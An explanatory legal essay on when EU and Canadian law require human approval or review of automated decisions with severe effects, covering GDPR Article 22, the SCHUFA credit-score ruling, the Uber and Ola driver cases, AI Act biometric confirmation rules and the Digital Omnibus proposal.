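# Legal thresholds that require a human decision when an automated decision has severe effects

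## How a severity threshold works

A severity threshold is the point at which a decision's effects are serious enough that a law requires human involvement. An organisation may leave decisions below the threshold to software, but above it a person must make the decision, confirm it, or be available to review it. The European Union and the Canadian government both have such rules, but they use different methods to set the threshold.

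Two invented cases show that human correction can repair some harms better than others. In the first, a bank's software refuses an online loan application. The applicant asks for a review, an employee finds that the software counted one debt twice, and the bank lends the money a week late. In the second, a camera system at a railway station compares faces with a police watchlist and wrongly identifies a passer-by as a wanted suspect. Officers arrest him in front of his children and hold him until the next morning, when somebody compares the two photographs properly. The police delete the match and apologise. Both errors had serious effects, and a person eventually corrected each one. The correction repaired most of the harm to the loan applicant but very little of the harm to the arrested man, because he had already spent the night in a cell.

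### The four parts of a threshold rule

Anyone drafting a severity threshold has to specify which decisions the rule covers, how to measure severity, what the human must do, and whether the human acts before or after the effect.

The severity of a decision's effects matters only if the rule covers that decision. Drafters can limit coverage by who decides (any organisation, or only government departments), by subject matter, and by how much of the work the software does. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human has a meaningful part, so it does not apply if an employee really weighs the case. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law from the London boroughs' technology office, treats human review both as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and as a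 task that data protection law imposes. Canada's rule, by contrast, applies to both full and partial automation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, even where the software only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer decides.

The law can measure severity by a verbal standard, a score or a list. Somebody applies a verbal standard, such as "significant", to the effect on the particular person. Officials work out a score for the whole system before they switch it on. A list classes certain kinds of system as serious, so nobody has to measure the effects afterwards. A verbal standard can take account of each person's circumstances, which matter because the same refused loan may be a nuisance to one applicant and cause another to lose a home. But the bank has to guess how a court will later read the word. A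 score is easier to plan around, but every decision from the system gets the same treatment, even the trivial ones. A list is the most certain method, but it omits anything the drafters did not think of.

The human's task also varies. A person may decide the case afresh, confirm or reject the software's output, or re-examine a finished decision after a complaint. Any of these can become a formality. For example, an employee who clicks "accept" four hundred times a day may not be making any of those decisions. LOTI's report calls for review that is timely, meaningful, competent and more than a token gesture, which is sensible but leaves much unspecified.

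A human can either decide before the decision takes effect, which is prior approval, or re-examine it afterwards, usually because the affected person asks, which is later review. The distinction depends on when the decision takes effect, not when the software produces its output. The law firm Burges Salmon recalls guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that meaningful human involvement should come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. Such involvement can still be prior approval. For example, if the software refuses a loan and an employee checks the refusal before the bank sends it, the check is prior approval because the refusal has not yet taken effect.

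Prior approval protects people who never learn that software was involved in their case. Later review mostly protects those who find out, know they can object and have the patience to do so, and the decision may stay in force while they wait. But prior approval is slow, and sometimes there is no time for it. *Recital 35*, a paragraph of the preamble to the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, illustrates both points. A judge or an independent authority should, in principle, authorise each police use of live biometric identification in public places before it starts, unless the situation is too urgent to obtain authorisation first. This approval covers the use of the system and does not confirm that any particular match is right.

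### The three instruments

The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state, although police work on crime falls under a separate directive. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. This right has exceptions if the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated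 individual decision-making*. Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and has since relaxed it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is issued to government departments by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration. It is not a statute and does not bind private companies. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, by the Government of Canada's count, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It covers systems that departments developed or bought after the compliance deadline, and older systems that they have significantly modified. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated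 Decision-Making* provides for enforcement through any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board finds appropriate. These measures are internal to government and weaker than the fines that data protection regulators can impose on companies.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and, like the GDPR, binds directly. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024,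 but the two-person rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Set out by the four parts, the rules look like this:

| Part of the rule | GDPR, Article 22 | Canada's directive | AI Act, Article 14(5) |
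|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions it covers | Solely automated decisions about a person, by almost any organisation | Federal administrative decisions, with full or partial automation | Any action or decision that rests on a remote biometric identification |
| Measure of severity | A verbal standard: legal or similarly significant effect | A questionnaire score that gives an impact level from I to IV | None at the time of use, since the Act already lists the type of system |
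| The human's task | Take the decision or, under an exception, intervene on request | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Two people separately confirm the match |
| Timing | Before the effect or, under an exception, often after it | Before the effect | Before the effect |

The bank in the invented case would probably rely on the contract exception, so its customer would get a review after the decision. The case of the man at the station is harder to classify. From December 2027, two people would have to confirm his match before anyone arrested him, unless his country's law exempts the police from this check.

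### Size, probability, duration, reversibility and compensability

People call an effect "serious" for several different reasons, and a threshold may respond to some of them and not to others.

- Size is how much worse off the person is while the effect lasts: a refused mortgage is a larger effect than a refused overdraft.
- Probability is how likely the effect is to happen: a system that causes one wrongful arrest a day is more dangerous than one that causes one a year, though each arrest is just as bad.
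- Duration is how long the effect lasts: a department may suspend a benefit for two days or for two years.
- Reversibility is whether a later correction of the decision can undo the effect: an official can reinstate a cancelled permit but cannot take back a night in a cell.
- Compensability is whether money or a substitute can make good the harm: back pay covers a month's missing benefit, and no sum replaces a last visit to a dying parent.

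These often occur together, but they don't have to. A night in a cell is short, but nobody can undo it. An excessive interest rate can run for ten years, and a refund with interest will still more or less settle the matter. Reversibility and compensability are the closest pair, but they also differ. If a department scraps a seized van by mistake, the owner will never get that van back but can usually buy another with the payment, so the harm is irreversible but compensable. Reversibility can also depend on whether one considers the decision or its consequences. The bank can reverse its refusal in a minute, but if the seller of the house has meanwhile found another buyer, the reversal comes too late for the applicant, and the loan case starts to look more like the one at the station.

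Of the three rules in the table, only the Canadian one lists duration and reversibility as factors to assess. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire behind the impact levels, includes impact questions on both, as well as on rights, health and economic interests. The right in Article 22 depends on legal and significant effects and mentions neither factor. The two-person rule doesn't mention them either, although its drafters arguably had arrests and other hard-to-undo effects in mind when they singled out biometric identification. Elsewhere in the AI Act, Article 7(2) requires the European Commission to consider, when it amends the list of high-risk uses, how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed.

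### Why use a threshold at all

Staff time is the obstacle to requiring human judgment in every decision. Suppose a benefits office makes a million decisions a year and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours, or the full working year of roughly a hundred employees. Reviewing only the gravest 5 per cent would take about five employees. Universal review would also delay people with good claims, who wait in the same queue as everyone else. Organisations that handle large volumes of cases already ration human attention for their own reasons. Burges Salmon cites credit scoring for loans and content moderation on online platforms as systems that use automated triage backed by human reviewers.

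Lawmakers express this idea through the principle of proportionality. Under Article 14(3) of the AI Act, oversight must be commensurate with a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The Canadian directive borrows from administrative law, which entitles people to more procedural fairness when a decision is more significant. Cost also affects when safeguards take effect. The EU's regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, along with the two-person rule. One stated reason was that implementation costs were likely to rise because technical standards and national authorities were late.

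The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the software gets a case wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer notices, *H* the harm if nobody does, and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewing every case before the effect is worth the money when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

If the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, reviewers catch half of the errors and a review costs €10, the break-even harm is €1,000. Review is therefore well worth the cost for mortgage refusals, but not for refusals of a €50 voucher. The calculation is crude, partly because it puts a price on harms that may not have one. But it explains why a threshold based on the size of the harm is attractive. Lawmakers seldom know *p* or *q* for systems that nobody has built yet, but they have some idea of *H*.

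Later review costs the organisation much less than prior approval, because it pays only for the cases that people contest. But later review can save at most the part of *H* that a correction or a payment can still repair. For the loan applicant who gets the money a week late, that part is nearly all of *H*, so later review does almost as well as prior approval. For the man in the cell, it is close to nothing, and would be even if the police had held him for only an hour. The repairable share does not depend on the size of *H*. So a legislator who reserves prior approval for the largest effects, and leaves the rest to later review, is assuming that the smaller harms are also the repairable ones, which is not obvious. For all three instruments, the question is whether a test of size finds the harms that later review cannot repair.

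## Legal and similarly significant effects under the GDPR

The French rule from which Article 22 of the GDPR descends applied whether the effects were large or small. The threshold of a legal or "similarly significant" effect was added later.

### From France's 1978 law to the GDPR

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link the files that different departments held on each citizen. The scandal led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Government bodies and private organisations could consult such a profile, but could not base this kind of decision on it alone.

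The French rule depended on what the computer was used to assess. It covered assessments of a person's reliability, whether a job or a library card was at stake, but not the calculation of a tax bill from a salary, however large the bill.

The European Commission at first copied this approach. Its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive covered automated decisions that assessed a person's conduct. Its revised proposal of 1992 focused on the effect instead, covering decisions "adversely affecting" the person. The Commission also warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

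Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive set the first EU-wide severity threshold for automated decisions. It covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them, and that were based on processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or reliability.

The GDPR, which replaced the directive, removed the evaluation condition from the article itself, although recital 71, which explains Article 22, still refers to it. It added explicit consent as an exception and put "similarly" before "significantly", so non-legal effects must be comparable in weight to legal ones. It also closed a gap in the directive's safeguards, under which a company that had granted a customer's request for a contract did not have to give the customer a way to put their point of view. Without the evaluation condition, whether a solely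 automated decision falls under the article now depends in most cases on the size of its effect.

### The clauses of Article 22

Paragraph 1 covers decisions that are solely automated and above the threshold. Recital 71 extends "decision" to measures, and the EU Court of Justice later held in SCHUFA that a credit score is a decision in some circumstances. The paragraph expressly includes profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour, but does not require it. A speeding fine that software issues from a camera reading is an automated decision even if nobody has profiled the driver.

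Paragraph 2 contains the three exceptions.

The contract exception applies if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Regulators read "necessary" strictly, so an automated decision does not qualify if the organisation could effectively reach the same goal by a less intrusive method. But they accept that a large volume of cases can make automation necessary. Their guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without first using software to remove the irrelevant ones.

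The second exception applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. Germany has used the exception for insurance. Under section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants the claim in full, or if it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment and offers human intervention when it refuses. France has used the exception for public administration. Its 1978 law, as amended in 2018, lets government bodies take some individual decisions by algorithm, but a human must take part in deciding any administrative appeal, and automated profiles are still banned in court decisions. The French Constitutional Council added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control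 and validation.

The exception for explicit consent requires an express statement from the person. The general rules on consent also apply, so the person must be free to refuse and can withdraw later. Recital 43 warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. Employers have a similar difficulty, since a job applicant who declines automated screening may reasonably fear being rejected for it.

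When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards and advises against taking such decisions about children. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22(3) does not apply and that law sets the safeguards.

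Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data that identify a person. An organisation may base an Article 22 decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. A life insurer therefore cannot rely on contractual necessity alone to let software refuse applicants on the basis of their medical history. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data such as a spouse's name may also count as sensitive if somebody can infer a sensitive trait from them. The restriction depends on the type of data, not on how severe the effect is.

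People can use these safeguards only if they know about the decision. Articles 13 to 15 therefore require the organisation to tell them that it makes such decisions, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) forbids these decisions or gives people a right to object to them. For example, a bank's software might refuse 10,000 loan applicants in a year without the bank relying on any exception, and 200 of them might object. Under a right to object, the bank has to deal only with those 200, whereas under a prohibition it has broken the law 10,000 times and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

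The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right rather than a prohibition. It gives the person "the right not to be subject to" the decision, and it sits in the chapter on individual rights, beside the right of access and the right to object. On the same day in 2016, the EU adopted a separate directive on police data, and Article 11 of that directive expressly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions. Presumably the drafters could have used the same verb in the GDPR. There was also a precedent for a right under the 1995 directive, because Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 let individuals send a written notice requiring an organisation not to take such decisions about them. French law, by contrast, prohibited the decisions whether or not anybody complained.

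The structure of Article 22 supports reading it as a prohibition rather than a right to object. If organisations could automate decisions freely until somebody objected, they would have little reason to collect explicit consent or to show that a contract made the decision necessary. According to recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which makes sense only if the law otherwise forbids them. A right to object also would not help someone who doesn't know that a computer made the decision.

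Regulators interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in guidelines finalised in February 2018. The Court of Justice settled the point in SCHUFA on 7 December 2023, holding that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle and that individuals do not have to invoke it. This was the stronger reading, and I think the exceptions make it unavoidable.

### How regulators measure significance

The standard reading of "similarly significant" comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251) of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. The Board endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR began to apply.

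Legal effects are easier to identify than similarly significant ones. A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The guidelines' examples include cancelling a contract, denying a housing or child benefit, and refusing entry at a border.

For other effects, the regulators ask whether they are great or important enough to be worthy of attention. The decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

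- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

These criteria are alternatives, so a short effect can still qualify if it changes the person's circumstances enough. "Prolonged or permanent" refers to duration, and a permanent impact is often irreversible, but the guidelines include no separate test for whether a correction would repair the harm. Because the decision need only have the "potential" for such effects, an organisation can classify a type of decision before it knows what will happen to any particular person.

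Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The guidelines add access to health services and university admissions. The bank's automated loan refusal in the earlier example therefore clearly meets the threshold.

Whether targeted advertising crosses the threshold can depend on the person who sees it. The regulators think most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, including a fashion advertisement shown to women of a certain age in Brussels. But it could cross the threshold if a company repeatedly advertises high-interest loans to somebody it knows to be in financial difficulty, who may sign up and fall further into debt. Prices can also cross the threshold if they are high enough to keep a person from using a service.

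The regulators concede that the threshold is hard to define precisely, and a company often has to classify its decisions without knowing which customers are vulnerable.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, tested the standard in the Amsterdam courts, where Dutch companies in both corporate groups were responsible for the drivers' data. The District Court decided three cases in March 2021, and the Court of Appeal gave three rulings on 4 April 2023.

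The District Court set the threshold fairly high. It accepted that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers had some influence on how the contract worked, but found no legal or significant effect. It did find such an effect in Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay, because these changed what a driver was entitled to under the contract. The court held that an automatic block on an Uber account, pending contact with the driver about suspected fraud, fell below the threshold because it had no prolonged or permanent effect.

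The Court of Appeal took a broader view and applied Article 22 to ride allocation, fare calculation, driver ratings, fraud probability scores and the deactivation of accounts for suspected fraud. Rides and fares determine what drivers earn, and deactivation can end both their contract and their income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

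The disagreement about ride allocation is partly about how to measure the effect on drivers. One badly allocated ride might cost a driver only £2, but losing £2 on each of 60 rides a week adds up to £6,000 over 50 weeks. An organisation will put the system below the threshold if it assesses each decision separately, but above it if it looks at the driver's yearly income. The appeal court's approach makes more sense for software that makes the same small decision about the same person thousands of times.

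A driver locked out for one Saturday night loses that night's fares. Compensation could make up for the loss, but reopening the account on Sunday would not. The District Court did not account for this when it asked how long the effect of the temporary block lasted.

On appeal, the drivers mainly won information. Because the decisions fell under Article 22, the companies had to explain the logic behind them and could not cite trade secrets to refuse altogether. The explanation can help a driver contest a dismissal, but the driver receives it only after being dismissed.

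### How the exceptions turn a ban into later review

The prohibition on automated decisions with severe effects amounts to a requirement of prior human approval if no exception applies. If an organisation can rely on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it only to provide human intervention to those who ask, which usually means review after the decision.

The severity of the effect determines whether a decision falls under Article 22, but not when a human has to act. A customer refused a modest loan and a driver who loses their livelihood have the same minimum safeguards, and the article has no separate rule requiring a human to approve the more severe decision in advance.

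The review may also be slow. Under Article 12(3), the organisation must tell the person what it has done about a request without undue delay and within one month, but it may extend this by two further months for complex or numerous requests. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A driver deactivated on 1 March who asks for a review the same day might wait until 1 June for an answer. If the driver had to give up a flat in April because they could not pay the rent, back pay could cover the lost fares but would not restore the flat.

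A regulator could still argue that the GDPR requires a human check before a decision whose effects nobody can repair. Article 22(3) requires "suitable" safeguards and lists three rights only as a minimum, and a prior human check may be the only suitable safeguard for such a decision. Organisations must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use systematic and extensive automated evaluation to take decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that assessment may lead them to add a human check. But the regulator's argument would rest on the general word "suitable", and a company planning its staffing will more likely look at the three rights that the article lists.

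How often people get prior approval depends largely on how narrowly regulators and courts read the exceptions, above all the word "necessary" in the contract exception.

### The Digital Omnibus proposal

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies two changes to Article 22. The first would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a provision on when organisations may take one. The second would change how organisations read "necessary" in the contract exception, allowing them to use it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

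Member states have revised the first change. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, again words the provision as a right, but keeps the Commission's point about contracts in its explanatory recital.

| Part of Article 22 | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
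|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | A right not to be subject to the decision | Organisations may take the decision only under an exception | A right not to be subject to the decision, unless an exception applies |
| Contract exception | The decision must be necessary for the contract | The same, even if a human could take the decision | The recital keeps the Commission's clarification |
| Safeguards for contract and consent | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and to contest | Unchanged | Unchanged in substance |

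Critics object to both changes. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reads the current law as a general ban that the Commission wants to abandon. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion of February 2026, continued to support the prohibition in principle.

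The critics' case against the new opening rule is weaker than it looks. Allowing a decision "only where" an exception applies forbids it everywhere else, so the two wordings are logically equivalent. The new wording could also have ended the dispute about whether people must invoke Article 22. But courts might apply the rule differently, because they tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may read the conditions of a permission more generously. People would also lose an express individual right, which is easier to plead than a condition on somebody else's conduct.

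The contract clause would matter more in practice. A small bank with two loan officers and thirty applications a week can hardly claim today that it needs software to decide alone. With the Commission's clause it could automate anyway, because the contract would only have to require a decision, not an automated one, and every loan requires a decision on whether to lend. Under the same recital, a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but it would not have to consider whether a person could decide instead.

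The best argument for the clause is that a human could take almost any decision, given enough time and staff. If that were enough to make automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and companies would have to rely on consent that customers give without much thought. In their recruitment example, regulators already accept that human review is impractical at high volumes, so the Commission can present the clause as a clarification. According to the Council's draft, the Commission has also given assurances that the package is not intended to weaken protections. However, the recruitment example depends on an exceptional number of applications, while the clause would also apply to an employer that receives thirty a week.

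Some supporters of reform doubt that new wording alone will achieve much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the whole package, argues that without institutional reform the same authorities would read the new exemptions as narrowly as the old rules. The proposal is milder than Britain's replacement of Article 22, which allows most automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects even when none of the three exceptions applies.

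Neither version would change the severity threshold. Organisations that take Article 22 decisions could not use the package's new exemption from the duty to tell people how their data is used, so those affected should still learn that software made the decision. However, people would review more of the decisions above the threshold afterwards instead of approving them beforehand.

An early Council compromise on the proposal appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on a later text on 7 October 2026 and adopted a mandate on 21 October. They kept amending the package between June and October, so the June draft indicates the Council's position on Article 22 but may not match its final wording.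 Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), though the German objections it describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The European Parliament seems likely to take the opposite position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the text largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), from Austria's Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), describes the text as strengthening those safeguards. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start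 only then. Until an agreed text takes effect, organisations must follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

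## When a credit score counts as a decision

One company often calculates a score that another uses to turn people down. Article 22 does not specify which of them made the decision. A German borrower's complaint about SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, brought the question to the EU Court of Justice. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The Court had never interpreted Article 22 before (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023).

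### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells businesses an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as they did.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

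OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted SCHUFA's defence, because in practice the score normally determined whether a lender would offer a contract and on what terms. In October 2021 they referred two questions to the Court of Justice. They asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it and, if not, whether the GDPR prevents Germany from setting extra conditions for scoring.

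Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the Court on the case, classed this kind of scoring as profiling in a March 2023 opinion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023). The judges later cited the opinion for a broad reading of the word "decision".

### The three conditions

The Court held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

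The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court concluded from the article's wording and the mention of measures in recital 71 that the term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which satisfied the second condition. The Court looked at automation in the agency's process, not the bank's, so the score is still automated even if a bank employee reads it before refusing the loan.

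On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that such a score affects the person at least significantly.

Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The Wiesbaden judges thought that only section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could provide one, but they had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left them to decide whether section 31 was compatible with EU law, and warned that if it was not, SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition on automated decisions.

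### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court saw two problems with SCHUFA's argument that its score was mere preparation and the bank's refusal was the only decision.

One concern was that companies could circumvent Article 22. The article clearly covers a lender that calculates its own scores and refuses people automatically. But if the lender buys the scores from an agency, the agency could say that it decides nothing, and the lender could have an employee sign the refusals and say that a human decides. The applicant would be in the same position, but neither company would admit to making a solely automated decision.

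SCHUFA's reading could also have left OQ unable to find out why she was refused. The agency would not have had to explain the logic of the score, because on that reading it had made no decision. The bank might have had to, but banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

### Reliance and severity

The Court's reasoning on the third condition combines two tests, one of reliance (how far the outcome depends on the score) and one of severity (how serious that outcome is for the person). The finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" is evidence of reliance but not of severity. The judgment does not mention how much OQ wanted to borrow or what for. The Court could perhaps take severity for granted, because automatic credit refusals are one of the examples in recital 71.

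In other cases the two tests can give different results. Suppose an online shop relies entirely on a score to decide whether customers may pay for a €40 jacket by invoice. A customer with a low score can still pay by card and loses perhaps €5 worth of convenience. Now suppose a mortgage lender treats the score as one factor among several, so that a low score raises the chance of refusal by 15 percentage points. If losing the mortgage costs the applicant €20,000, the low score has an expected cost of €3,000, which is 600 times the cost to the shop's customer. Yet the mortgage score may fall outside Article 22 because the lender does not draw on it strongly enough, and the severity of the effect does not make up for that.

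### Three lenders

Suppose an agency sends scores from 0 to 100 to three lenders, and each lender has 1,000 applicants who score below 40.

| Lender's practice | Outcome for the 1,000 low scorers | Is the agency's score a decision? | Is the lender's refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses below 40 | Software refuses all 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Usually refuses below 40 | Employees refuse 950 and approve 50 | Probably | Only if the employees' check is a formality |
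| Weighs the score with income, debts and job history | Employees refuse 550 and approve 450 | Probably not | No |

The first lender is the easy case. Both companies make automated decisions, and each needs an exception, because applicants who score below 40 never reach an interview with a loan officer. The long interview that applicants above 40 may still face doesn't change this.

The second lender resembles the bank in the SCHUFA case because it refuses 95 per cent of low scorers. But a high refusal rate does not prove that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores often also have low incomes or large debts. A better test compares low scorers with applicants who have the same finances and a good score. If the lender refuses 20 per cent of those applicants, the score makes a difference of 75 percentage points, and the lender clearly draws strongly on it. If it refuses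 90 per cent of them, the difference is only 5 points, and it would have refused most of the low scorers anyway. The Court did not require this comparison and accepted the national court's factual findings, as it normally does.

The third lender refuses 55 per cent of low scorers. If it refuses 40 per cent of otherwise similar people with good scores, about 150 of the 1,000 have lost a loan because of the score. The score is probably not a decision under the Court's test, so these 150 cannot use Article 22 against the agency. They would have a claim against the lender if software rather than an employee weighed the score, because the lender's refusal would then be solely automated.

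The agency may have calculated all three sets of scores in the same way, but whether it has made a decision depends on how its customers use them.

### Objections to the test

Critics can fairly call "draws strongly" vague. The judgment describes the necessary reliance in several ways: the third party draws "strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". These descriptions are not equivalent. A score that changes the outcome of half of all applications might play a determining role in each of those without leading to refusal in almost all cases. The Court set no percentage and did not explain whether to measure reliance for each lender, type of contract or applicant.

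The best reply is that a fixed percentage would be easy to evade. If the limit were a 90 per cent refusal rate for low scorers, a lender could approve a random 11 per cent of them and otherwise continue as before. Courts also routinely apply verbal standards, and "similarly significant" is hardly more precise than this one. This is a reasonable defence of the test for judges, but an agency still has to guess in advance whether its product is legal.

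The second objection is that the test imposes duties on a company that does not control the outcome. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by Boardman and Lölfing of the law firm Bird & Bird, summarises the test as meaning that an agency engages in automated decision-making when lenders "rely heavily" on its scores. A lender could therefore change the agency's legal position by reorganising its loan department, perhaps without telling the agency. The agency also can't provide the most useful remedy, because its employee can correct a score but cannot order the bank to lend.

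However, the agency has more control than this suggests. It sells scores for use in deciding on contracts, and it can require its customers to disclose how they use them. It also holds the data and the formula, so only it can explain a score or find the mistake in it. If an agency has recorded somebody else's debt under OQ's name, a correction there would help her with every lender that asks for her score, while a review at one bank might get her one loan. The agency can be responsible for the score and the bank for the refusal, which the Court considered might also fall under Article 22.

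On balance, the credit agency is the right company to explain and correct scores, but it is poorly placed to provide a human decision about the loan. The SCHUFA ruling lets people assert their rights against the agency, but it does not settle what happens when a bank's employees follow the score without much thought. Austrian courts considered a similar question about a public employment service.

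### Austria's jobseeker scores

From 2016, Austria's public employment service (AMS) developed a system called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. The inputs included age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties and previous career, but not motivation, debts, addiction or housing. AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. A person's group affected which support measures and funding they could get, according to PPC Land, a news site.

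The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), recounts the dispute. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that outsiders could not enforce those guidelines and that an adviser might sometimes simply adopt the computer's result. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and considered the guidelines and training sufficient to keep advisers in charge.

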